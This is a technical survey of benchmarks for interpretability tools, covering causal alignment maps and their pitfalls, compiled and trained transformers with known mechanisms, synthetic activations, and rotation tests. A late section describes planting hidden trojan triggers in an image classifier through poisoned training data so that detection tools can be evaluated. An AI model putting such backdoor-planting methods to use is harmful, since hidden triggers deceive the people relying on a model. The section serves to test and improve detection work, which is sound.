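- Each layer keeps different inputs distinct, so no information about the input disappears. The paper proves that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy this, ignoring rounding errors.
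- At each layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output. Some language models may violate this in theory, but it seems to hold well enough in practice.
- The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable can have its own coordinate, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, with at least one coordinate per layer left over.
- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map φ one layer at a time. Suppose a layer is supposed to hold the variable "the left pair matches" from the equality task. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many sets of activations, while a single coordinate has uncountably many possible values. φ can therefore give each set of activations a unique number in every coordinate. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole input, which determines whether the left pair matches.

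Swapping that coordinate between two inputs usually creates a combination that no ordinary input produces. Nothing so far determines which activations the inverse map should return for this combination, so the proof can choose them. The combination identifies both the source and the base, which together determine the algorithm's output. The proof chooses unused activations from which the rest of the network will produce that output. Each output has uncountably many such activations, so they never run out.

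The map has become an infinite lookup table that contains the algorithm. The network only has to turn the selected activations into an output, so we cannot tell from a perfect IIA whether the network ever compared the left pair.

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a similar problem in philosophy. They argued that if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed, it becomes trivial to claim that a system carries out a computation. David Chalmers replied that the parts of the system must also have the right causal relations. Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the new theorem as a stronger version of the old argument, because it applies even when the mapping preserves causal relations.

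They nevertheless accept these mappings as implementations in a minimal sense, because each gives someone real control over the network. Suppose a circuit computes the left equality L and the final answer Y, but never computes the right equality R separately. Since Y is true exactly when L and R agree, L and Y together determine R. An invertible recoding from (L, Y) to (L, R) therefore turns the circuit into the standard two-step algorithm. Changing a variable in the recoded version may require replacing whole functions in the original circuit, so many people would deny that the circuit uses the standard algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard consider the recoding a legitimate description that may be a poor explanation, especially if it doesn't help predict what the system will do with new inputs.

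### What happened when researchers trained the maps

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find, so *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also reports attempts to train one. The equality network had three layers of 16 neurons and solved the task more than 99 per cent of the time. With orthogonal maps, IIA for the equality variables dropped sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network held them in an accessible form. With reversible networks as the maps, IIA was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence of location. On an equality network with random, untrained weights, the most complex map still scored over 80 per cent on new test inputs, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

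More freedom can also make rival algorithms indistinguishable. In another task, a network could combine three comparisons as "(A and B) or (B and C)" or as the logically equivalent "B and (A or C)". With orthogonal maps, the second algorithm scored clearly higher in the later layers, where the first fell towards 50 per cent. With reversible networks, both algorithms scored almost perfectly.

The language-model experiments used indirect object identification, in which a model given "Ana and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a coin to" should answer "Ana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose between the first and second name. The researchers tested four models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the 160M and 410M models learned the task, but reversible networks produced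 near-perfect alignments in randomly initialised models of every size. They also produced alignments in the trained 31M and 70M models, which cannot do the task, although accuracy was lower than with random weights. One possible reason is that activations in small models concentrate in a few directions late in training, which makes it harder for the map to recover the input.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A plausible explanation is that IIA scores only runs in which the tool has made a swap, so the map has a chance to supply the right answer in each one. The network's failures on ordinary inputs don't lower the score.

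The 410M model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every checkpoint, even before training began, while maps with one or two layers did so only later. The orthogonal map followed the model's own progress much more closely and approached a perfect score only at the end. The researchers find this intuitively persuasive as evidence for linear storage, but they could not justify the inference formally. The orthogonal map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that it too may have learned part of the task.

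The theorem covers an algorithm that copies the first item and computes the answer from it, but every kind of map scored about 50 per cent for this algorithm on the trained equality network. With only 1,000 training examples, the reversible network reached over 99 per cent on them. With 1,280,000, it never exceeded 55 per cent even on the training set, probably because it was too small to represent such a complicated function. The equality network kept every sampled input distinct but pushed some very close together. The smallest distance between two of them fell from about 0.085 at the input to 0.0003 in the third layer.

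The main language-model test used new sentences but could reuse names from training. When the researchers used entirely different names, even complex maps failed on the randomly initialised 410M model. On the trained model, the reversible network still scored perfectly and the orthogonal map did reasonably well. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that a tool can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on unfamiliar inputs. Finding a map that works can therefore still be informative, provided that a map that has memorised its training data would fail the test.

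### Straight directions can also mislead

Restricting tools to linear maps avoids the lookup table but still allows some false discoveries. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can join two unrelated directions and make them look like one causal variable. One direction separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output.

Their main example is a false rule of English in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one. Suppose a normal language model has an added neuron that records the subject's gender but cannot affect the output, because it has no connections to anything later. The neuron's value is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman", while the value along a separate direction that the model does use is −1 for a singular subject and positive for a plural one. Sentences with the subjects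 "man" and "woman" then have the coordinates (−3, −1) and (3, −1).

Now suppose a tool rotates the axes by 45 degrees and swaps the coordinate that lies halfway between gender and number. Copying this coordinate from the "woman" sentence moves the "man" sentence by (3, 3), to (0, 2). The number coordinate is now positive, so the model chooses a plural verb. The swap passes the test for a gender rule that the model doesn't have. A map that can also stretch the space can produce the same result with a much weaker gender signal.

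Sutter and colleagues proved that an invertible linear map of this kind exists if the inputs form sufficiently tight and well-separated groups along one direction and if another direction controls the output. A similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions. They then trained maps that rotated the activations and applied a further linear transformation to just two coordinates. These maps produced the false gender rule in Pythia-1B, where rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect.

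The same maps found a "carry" variable in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that can add two-digit numbers. In 38 + 25, for instance, switching off the carry should change the answer from 63 to 53. A researcher might well expect to find this variable, and an existing benchmark includes it. Yet the model's addition hardly depended on the two dimensions that the map used. Removing them left its accuracy at 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.1 per cent for the intact model and for models missing two random dimensions.

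Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other components might have compensated for the loss. But they also found that the direction separating the inputs was at right angles to the direction changing the answers, while the two aligned in a control test on ordinary subject-verb agreement. Together, these results make a false discovery the more likely explanation. Defining a parasite feature still depends on informally judging that two directions operate independently, so a benchmark cannot yet detect every case automatically.

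### Remedies from the probing debate

Researchers faced a version of this problem with probes in the late 2010s. A simple probe could miss a concept that the network stored in a complicated way, while a powerful one could learn the concept itself. For example, if the activations identify each word, a powerful probe can memorise which words are nouns even if the network has no record of parts of speech. Interventions seemed to avoid this problem because they test whether information affects the network's behaviour. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that the choice of alignment map reintroduces the problem, and that the probing debate never settled it. The remedies from that period are still useful, but each relies on its own assumption.

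Control tasks, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, measure a probe's ability to memorise. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, trains the same kind of probe to predict these labels, and subtracts the accuracy on them from the accuracy on the real concept. A large difference suggests that the original probe did more than memorise. Researchers have since applied control tasks to causal analysis. The method assumes that memorising arbitrary labels requires the same abilities as getting the real task right without the network's help. This is doubtful for a simple rule such as equality, which a map may be able to learn even if it can't memorise thousands of random labels.

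Description-length scoring, introduced by Voita and Titov in 2020, also counts how hard the concept is to extract. The score is the number of bits needed to send the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. In one version, the sender transmits the labels in batches and retrains the probe after each batch, so that later labels take fewer bits as the predictions improve. A probe that needs many examples therefore gets a worse score than one that learns quickly, even if they end up equally accurate. The assumption is that information a probe can learn easily is also easy for the network to use. The score still depends on the type of probe and how the researcher trains it.

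Pimentel and colleagues suggested in 2020 that researchers plot accuracy against complexity instead of choosing one probe. For alignment maps, this would show that an eight-layer map matches the 410M Pythia model before training, whereas simpler maps succeed only after training. A single score from either map would not show that change. But the curve requires a measure of complexity that is fair to different kinds of map, since ten layers of one design may be less powerful than two layers of another. Researchers would also still have to decide where on the curve a result becomes convincing.

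Testing on unseen kinds of input addresses memorisation more directly. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can say whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child has learned a general method, it should also work with arrows that the child can tell apart. For a language model that checks whether a price lies within a range, the equivalent might be switching from dollars to Turkish lira. They cite evidence that causal variables found with linear maps help predict whether models will succeed on such variants.

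This remedy assumes that the designer knows which differences should not matter to the algorithm. New random samples are not enough, since the map for the untrained equality network scored over 80 per cent on those. A good result also doesn't show the form in which the network stores a concept, because both linear and non-linear maps worked on new names in the trained Pythia model. A parasite feature might also pass this test, because a direction that separates "man" from "woman" may work equally well for "king" and "queen". Of the four remedies, testing on unseen kinds of input has the strongest direct support from the alignment experiments, but it works best alongside a limit on complexity.

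No one has settled whether the simplest successful map is usually the one that matches how the network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the appropriate restrictions to differ between tasks and between artificial and biological systems, in which case no single restriction will suit every benchmark.

### Setting and declaring a complexity budget

A complexity budget is a published limit on how freely a tool may translate activations. No published standard sets such a budget, so the following procedure is inferred from the experiments and remedies above.

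1. **Choose the permitted maps and give the reason.** *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) does this briefly by allowing only linear maps, on the grounds that success with a non-linear map certifies less. The description should also say whether a variable can occupy several dimensions and whether the map can stretch the space.

2. **Fix everything else that adds power.** This includes the number and width of a map's layers, the number of coordinates for each variable, the training examples and the number of attempts. In the equality experiments, wider maps and more coordinates both improved IIA. Tools should also get the same number of restarts, since the best of ten runs can look much better than a typical one.

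3. **Test the budget where a tool should fail.** Train the permitted maps on random networks and on trained networks that cannot do the task. If they score well above the baseline, reduce the budget or make the test inputs less familiar. If even the simplest map scores too high, publish that score beside the main result.

4. **Hold back whole kinds of input.** For indirect object identification, this means new names as well as new sentences. Choose these before anyone submits a tool, and check that the network itself can handle them.

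5. **Report several levels of complexity.** A benchmark might give separate results for neurons, rotations and small reversible networks, with the control scores at each level. Comparing tools within a level prevents one from winning merely because it uses a more powerful map.

6. **Include a network that the linear tools should find difficult.** BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, offers a small example in BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1*. Its model predicts eight features of a text, such as whether it mentions food, and represents seven of them linearly at a certain layer. Contestants had to find the eighth and explain its geometry. A case like this shows what a linear budget excludes.

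7. **Inspect the successful maps.** Remove the directions that a map uses and see whether the network's normal performance falls. Check too whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output. Neither check is conclusive, but together they can expose a parasite feature that a high IIA would hide.

8. **Limit the conclusion to the budget.** A low score means that the tool found no alignment with the permitted maps and training data. The network may still contain the variable in a form that the budget excludes.

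## Building networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can obtain a known mechanism by writing a network's weights directly, by training the network to imitate a program, or by designing its layers so that the working parts are easy to identify. They can also generate artificial activations without a network. Each method provides a known answer to check tools against, but it also fixes something that ordinary training would leave open.

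### Compiling a program into weights

RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing) is a small programming language whose instructions match the operations of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position in a sequence separately, as a transformer's MLP blocks do (the feed-forward networks between its attention layers). Others select certain positions and average the values found there, as an attention head does. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), which introduced RASP, shows how to work out from a program the minimum number of layers a transformer needs to run it. The ground truth for a network built from a RASP program therefore includes facts about its architecture before any weights are set.

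*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Its main example computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The program marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones, and averages their marks.

| Letter | x | a | c | x |
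|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr compiles such a program in six steps:

1. It draws a graph of the program's operations.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take.
3. It converts each operation into an MLP block or an attention head.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, in an order that respects their dependencies.
5. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, the list of numbers at each position that every layer reads from and adds to.
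6. It writes out the weight matrices.

The compiled counting network has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. The network has four blocks, but the first and last do nothing, because the architecture has to start with attention while this program needs an MLP first.

Ordinary training would be unlikely to produce these weights. Most are zero, and each variable lies exactly along its own axes, so anyone can read the mechanism from the activations. Tracr also multiplies the attention scores by 100, which gives an unselected position about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times the weight of a selected one. The network has no layer normalisation, the rescaling step that most transformers apply to their activations, and no superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions.

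A tool can exploit all this, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on a compiled network as a minimum requirement. They add that some tools might depend on properties that only real networks have, so a tool that fails on Tracr may still work on real networks.

They also tried to make the networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The counting network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. But compressing a sorting network slightly changed how it worked. The original recorded each item's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed version seemed to use the size of a single number. It sorted almost perfectly, but the compiler's annotations no longer described it exactly.

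In a newer variant of this approach, language models write the weights. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) forbade training and had an AI agent revise its hand-written weights over 30 to 50 rounds. With the strongest agent, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks reached 100 per cent accuracy on hidden examples. For the greatest common divisor, the agent built a block of three units that replaces a pair of numbers (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)), and repeated the block 1,000 times.

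The answer key here would be the agent's own account of what it built, which could be wrong. Mehta and colleagues checked this by giving a fresh session a description of at most 200 words and asking it to rebuild the network. The rebuilt algorithmic networks were all fully accurate and had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks rebuilt without the description. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture the design. The weights can still be as odd as Tracr's. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that networks written by language models to play a game were sparse, with some weights as high as 1,000, so their units behaved like on/off switches.

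### Training a network to follow a program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps Tracr's programs but replaces the compiled weights. It contains 86 small transformers, 85 of which learned to imitate a compiled network. The other learned a simplified circuit for indirect object identification.

The designers first choose which part of the new network will carry each step of the program. A head in the compiled network corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and an MLP block to the MLP block in that layer. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, usually more than the program needs, so some heads have no assigned job. Training then starts from random weights and minimises

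L = w₁ · L(interchange) + w₂ · L(strictness) + w₃ · L(behaviour)

where the w's set the balance between three penalties:

- **Interchange:** Swap one variable between two inputs in the compiled network, and swap the activations of the assigned component in the new network. Penalise any difference between the two outputs.
- **Strictness:** Swap the activations of a component that has no assigned variable. Penalise any departure from the correct output.
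- **Behaviour:** Run the new network without a swap and penalise wrong answers.

Earlier researchers had used only the first and last of these. Gupta and colleagues show how this can fail, using a network with three components, one of which should compute 3x + 2. Suppose it does, but the other two add x and −x to the output. For an input of 1, the network returns 5 + 1 − 1 = 5, and swapping the assigned component always gives the expected result. But if we replace the second component's value with the one it has for an input of 4, the output becomes 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. The strictness penalty detects that this supposedly idle component affects the answer, but the interchange penalty never does.

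For the 69 models added after the original evaluation, the designers swapped a random subset of the unassigned components at once, half of them on average. This makes the network less likely to develop backup components that take over when others fail.

InterpBench's ground truth identifies only whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Training doesn't specify whether a head's role depends on its attention pattern or on the information it copies, or which directions within a component carry the variable. This makes the benchmark less useful for testing tools meant to find directions, but it also avoids dictating the form of the concept inside a component.

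### How realistic are these networks?

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with ones that learned the same tasks through ordinary training. For the counting task, they made histograms of the weights in one matrix and measured the divergence between them, where zero means identical. The divergence from the ordinary network was 0.16 for the InterpBench-style network and 6.87 for the Tracr network. The InterpBench-style network therefore lacks Tracr's most obvious peculiarity, its unusual distribution of weights. This is weak evidence about mechanism, though, because shuffling a matrix's weights at random would leave its histogram unchanged.

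A second test used ACDC, a circuit discovery tool that removes connections whose loss barely affects the output. The researchers switched off everything outside the circuits ACDC found at various thresholds and measured each network's remaining accuracy. Over five tasks, the results for InterpBench-style networks had an average correlation of 0.80 with those for ordinary networks, compared with 0.57 for Tracr networks. Networks trained without the strictness penalty reached 0.86, so the penalty may make networks slightly less realistic, although the researchers consider the difference too small to support that claim.

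They also checked the answer key with interventions that the training had not used. Replacing one unassigned component's activations with their average had almost no effect. Setting them to zero had a larger effect. In one network, this changed the output on at least 75 per cent of the inputs for at least half of the unassigned components. This is probably because the strictness penalty lets a component add a constant amount, which the rest of the network may come to rely on.

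Replacing all the unassigned components with their averages at once also lowered the counting network's accuracy. It fell to zero when an answer had to be within 0.05 of the original, and to 84 per cent when it could be off by 0.25, a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. The key is therefore much more reliable for the swaps used in training than for other interventions, and this can distort circuit scores.

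The training also affects which tools do well. ACDC clearly outperformed two tools that use gradients to estimate how the output would respond to tiny changes. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until the swaps worked perfectly. A gradient-based tool might do better on a network with larger gradients. One version that averages gradients over several points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, so small gradients don't hurt all such tools.

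This approach is also hard to scale. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to add 30 programs to InterpBench. One failed to compile in time and 21 produced networks that did not reproduce the program's behaviour, which left eight. Gupta, who worked on *InterpBench*, calls the approach elegant in a retrospective but says that "things don't scale", partly because the number of possible interventions explodes as networks grow.

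### From finding a circuit to explaining it

InterpBench tests whether a tool can identify which components belong to a circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of its networks to test whether AI agents can explain what the components do. In their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, the agent receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs. It has to describe each component, give it one of five role labels and say what task the whole circuit performs. The researchers wrote the answer key by tracing each of the 163 components back to a variable in the RASP program. They left out indirect object identification because an agent might remember the published answer.

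The HyVE agent inspects a component's activations, proposes a role, then writes and runs code to test the proposal with interventions. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries again. The researchers ran HyVE with four language models.

| Language model | Correct role labels | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
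| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The label scores somewhat overstate the agents' ability. The correct label for 72 of the 163 components is "mapper", meaning a component that converts one value into another, so an agent that always chose it would score 44 per cent. The descriptions are a more demanding test. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. These grades agreed substantially with those of human judges. Khan and colleagues found that the stronger models usually started with reasonable hypotheses and failed later, through incomplete tests or broken code.

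The circuits are tiny, averaging about two components each. To test whether HyVE works beyond them, the paper also applies it to a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight of the ten components correctly. This is encouraging, but the answer key here came from earlier interpretability research rather than from a program.

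### Known units in a model that reads stories

None of the networks so far handles natural language in any depth. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer language models on short children's stories and changed the MLP blocks so that few neurons could be active at once. Each block computes

MLP(x) = V₂ · TopK(ReLU(V₁x))

where V₁x gives every neuron a value, ReLU removes the negative ones and TopK keeps only the K largest. In the main model, each block has 8,192 neurons and K is 8. The block's output is therefore always a sum of at most eight known vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation.

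The researchers trained 35 models, covering seven widths and five settings for K. One of these settings imposed no limit, so seven of the models are ordinary dense networks for comparison. All 35 used the same random seed and the same order of training data. Comparing them can show how width and sparsity matter, but not whether a result would hold with different starting weights.

We know which parts these models have, but not what the parts mean. Korznikov and colleagues tested meaning separately by having a language model describe a neuron from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were 87 per cent accurate for the sparse model and 61 per cent accurate for a dense model that predicted text equally well, where chance is 50 per cent. The sparse model's circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons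 (median 12) recovered at least 95 per cent of the model's original probability for the next word. The neurons are therefore a reasonable reference for tools that look for features. But no program specifies what the model should compute, so there is no reference for checking whether a tool has found the model's algorithm.

The researchers compared SAEs with transcoders on one layer. Transcoders have a similar design, but they predict an MLP block's output from its input rather than from the output itself. For each neuron's true output vector, the researchers found the closest vector that each tool had learned. The average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

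One possible objection is that the transcoder has almost the same structure as the block it was imitating. To address this, Korznikov and colleagues changed the tools' sparsity rules so that they no longer matched the block's. The transcoder kept its lead, for example by 0.66 to 0.38 with K set to 4. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because every version of the test used a network that contains a wide, sparse layer.

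The same model can provide a harder test. The researchers trained a dense block of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, with fairly small errors. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons. One responded to three separate kinds of context, which called for body parts, verbs and expressions of time. A benchmark could ask tools to recover the original units from this block, although the designer would have to allow for features that the imitation had lost.

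### Activations without a network

SynthSAEBench gives the most control over the correct answer because it replaces a network's activations with sums of known directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso place some features under broader ones and make some of these subcategories mutually exclusive, so "dog" and "bird" cannot both appear under "animal". About 34 of the 16,384 features are present at a time.

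They recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 directions, which is too few to recover every feature, because an SAE for a real language model probably also has too few. They use the F1 score to measure how cleanly each direction tracks one feature. The score is high only if a direction responds to most occurrences of its feature and to little else. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. Supervised probes averaged 0.97, but they were trained with the correct labels and covered only the most common features, so the two scores are not fully comparable.

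The benchmark also showed that Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations better than any other design but identified the features poorly. These SAEs choose directions one at a time, each time subtracting what the chosen direction explains. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the SAEs' reconstruction improved while their feature recovery got worse. On a real language model, a researcher would have seen the reconstruction improve but could not have directly measured the decline in feature recovery.

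### What each route fixes

| | Tracr | InterpBench | Sparse Transformer | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The whole program | Which component carries each variable | The MLP neurons and their vectors | Feature directions and strengths |
| Architecture | Transformer without layer normalisation | Small transformer | Five-layer transformer with sparse MLP blocks | None |
| Location | Reserved dimensions and assigned blocks | A chosen head or MLP block, or a whole layer | Single neurons in MLP blocks | One list of activations |
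| Form of the concept | Separate axes | Open within the component | One neuron per unit | One direction per feature |
| Starting weights | None, since the compiler writes the final ones | Random, followed by special training | Random, with one seed for all models | None |

The InterpBench column also applies to AgenticInterpBench, which adds a fixed vocabulary of roles. All the networks in the table are transformers, and SynthSAEBench avoids that restriction only because it has no computation to explain. For testing tools that claim to find algorithms, InterpBench makes the weakest assumption about form but a strong one about location. The Sparse Transformer has features that arose from real text, and SynthSAEBench has features that are known with certainty, so the two complement each other for testing tools that claim to find features.

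Running a tool on more than one of these networks can reveal what it depends on. If the tool succeeds on a Tracr network but fails on an InterpBench network that runs the same program, it may depend on Tracr's alignment of variables with the network's axes. The designer can test this more directly by changing only the axes.

### Rotating the activations

Suppose a compiled network stores one variable in its first neuron and another in its second. When only the first variable is on, the activation is (1, 0). Rotating the activations by 45 degrees turns this into (0.71, 0.71), so both neurons now respond to the first variable. When both variables are on, (1, 1) becomes (0, 1.41). The first neuron then outputs 0 even though the first variable is on, so a tool that reads one neuron at a time will get that variable's value wrong.

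The network's output can stay the same, because the next layer's weights can undo the rotation. If a unit in that layer has the weights (3, 5), it originally receives 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3. Rotating the weights in the same way gives (−1.41, 5.66), and the unit receives −1.41 × 0.71 + 5.66 × 0.71, which is again 3. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotation as a simple way to disguise a Tracr network.

The same trick works for an entire residual stream. If a block computes F(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), where σ is a function such as ReLU, and Q is the rotation, the designer replaces W₁ with W₁Qᵀ and W₂ with QW₂. Here Qᵀ is the reverse rotation. The new block, F′, then satisfies

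F′(Qx) = QW₂σ(W₁QᵀQx) = QF(x)

The block adds this result to Qx, so the new stream is always an exact rotation of the old one. The designer must also rotate the weights that write the input into the stream and those that read the final answer from it. *QuaRot* (2024), which uses such rotations to compress language models, credits Ashkboos and colleagues with the general theorem.

The rotation leaves the network's output unchanged, apart from rounding errors, only if the network undoes it before any step that treats the coordinates individually. ReLU is such a step, and it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) first, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves alone, and rotating back gives (1, −1), the wrong answer. So we can't freely rotate the neurons inside an MLP block. For transformers with ReLU, *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) allows only reordering these neurons or multiplying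 each by a positive number, with a matching correction afterwards.

Rotation can also conflict with normalisation. RMSNorm, a common type, divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. Rotation doesn't change that size, so it causes no problem once the designer has moved any per-coordinate scaling into the next weights, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so rotation can change its result. The subtraction turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), but rotating (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (0.71, 0.71), which the subtraction reduces to zero. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights, leaving an RMSNorm that permits rotation. Tracr's networks have no normalisation, so a designer could even stretch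 their residual stream if the next weights reverse the change.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary training produces similar differences. McCann compared nine copies of a small language model, Pythia-70m, trained from different random seeds. An SAE trained on one copy reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a single fitted rotation, it did nearly as well as on the copy it was trained on. The work comes from one independent researcher and covers only small models, but it suggests that a tool that needs particular axes may be relying on something that varies with the random seed.

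A benchmark designer could therefore test each tool on several random rotations of the same network. If the tool claims to find directions, its score should barely change across rotations. The comparison also has to account for how the tool measures effects. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, changed the axes of a Tracr network and found that the same circuit could look like a sum of separate effects under one set of axes and like interactions under another.

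Rotation removes only the assumption that concepts line up with the axes of the residual stream. Each step of the program stays in the same layer and head, and Tracr's attention remains unnaturally sharp. The product of one block's output weights and a later block's input weights doesn't change, because the two rotations cancel, so a tool that studies these products would still find the same sparse pattern. In the Sparse Transformer, the known units are neurons inside the MLP blocks, and the rotation does not change them. In SynthSAEBench, the directions are already random, so rotating them adds little.

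The variables are also still stored linearly, because the next layer begins by multiplying the activations by its weights, and no choice of weights can straighten a curve. To test tools on curved storage, a designer needs a network that learned to compute with it, such as the small recurrent networks that use a vector's length to record a symbol's position.

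## Planting a concept or behaviour through training

A benchmark designer can plant a known answer through the training data without specifying how the network stores it. Suppose someone relabels photographs that contain a fork as pictures of cicadas, then trains an image classifier on them. The known answer is that forks make this network output "cicada". This doesn't refer to any layer, neuron or direction, so it suits any architecture and any tool that can report the link. However, nobody knows which parts of the network carry out the behaviour, so the known answer can't be used to check a circuit. Training may also have changed the network in other ways, and a tool can score well by detecting those changes instead.

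### Hidden triggers in image classifiers

A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give an unexpected answer when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. They altered a small share of the photographs in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and fine-tuned the already trained network on the altered dataset.

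| Trigger | Change to the training data | Test images on which the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch, such as a smiley emoji | Paste a small picture into 1 image in 3,000 and change the label | 92–98% |
| Style, such as elephant skin | Redraw 1 image in 3,000 in the style of another picture and change the label | 82–100% |
| Natural feature, such as a fork | Change only the label of images that already contain the object, about 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

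The researchers took care that the network learned the intended trigger. They varied the colours of each patch and blurred its edges because the network might otherwise have learned to react to any sharp edge. Half of the patch and style triggers worked only on one class of image. For example, a green star changed the label of a wallet image to "orangutan". For every altered wallet image, the researchers also added the star to an image from another class and kept that image's original label, so the network had to learn the combination of star and wallet. Fine-tuning lowered the network's accuracy on ordinary images by 2.9 percentage points.

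The researchers first tested 16 tools that produce attribution maps. They gave each tool images containing a trigger patch and compared the pixels it highlighted with the patch's position. Most of the tools did little or no better than a simple edge detector. This test was easier than real use, because someone looking for an unknown fault would not have images that contain the trigger. The main test therefore used tools that generate images from scratch to show what drives the network towards a given answer. People looked at a tool's images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options.

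With the best of these tools, people picked the right trigger 49 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to beat that record. Entrants had to submit ten images or captions for each trigger, along with the code that produced them (MIT CSAIL, *Challenges and Prizes*), and the organisers then surveyed 100 people. One team set a new record by fine-tuning an image generator to produce patches that fool the network.

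The network also contained four natural-feature triggers that the original paper had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Teams could use any method but had only one guess per trigger. Of the five entries, two identified all four triggers, two identified three and one identified only the spoon. Secret answers make it harder to tune a tool to the benchmark, so these results are stronger evidence than success on published triggers.

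Both entries with perfect scores compared the altered network with a clean one. One ranked words by how much more strongly the altered network responded to them than an ordinary ImageNet network did. Someone auditing a real model may have no clean copy, so a benchmark should report results with and without access to one.

By the end of the competition, several tools had helped people find all the patch and natural-feature triggers, but style triggers remained difficult. The style triggers worked on at least 82 per cent of images and the natural ones on fewer than half, so the strength of the link between trigger and output doesn't explain the difficulty. Casper and colleagues leave open whether the tools fail to reveal styles or people fail to recognise them. The design can't separate these explanations because it scores the tool and the human viewer together. It also assumes that people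 can recognise the trigger. The competition report describes success at finding trojans as a basic sanity check, since not all real faults resemble them.

### Sentences with several known concepts

A trojan links one trigger to one answer, but concepts in ordinary text often occur together. If most of the cheerful sentences in a data set are about science, a tool that seems to have found "positive sentiment" may have found "science" instead. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a data set that lets a researcher control how often concepts occur together.

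The researchers generated sentences with a grammar, a set of rules that fills sentence templates with words. Each sentence is labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and scientific. The researchers could choose how strongly any two labels correlated, from independence to a perfect match. They generated 382,884 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

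The researchers ran these sentences through two existing models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, without training the models on them. They then trained probes and SAEs on the activations, so the correlations were in the tools' training data. This design needs separate evidence that the models represent the four concepts. The researchers provided it by training linear probes, each of which detected its own concept accurately and did no better than chance on the others.

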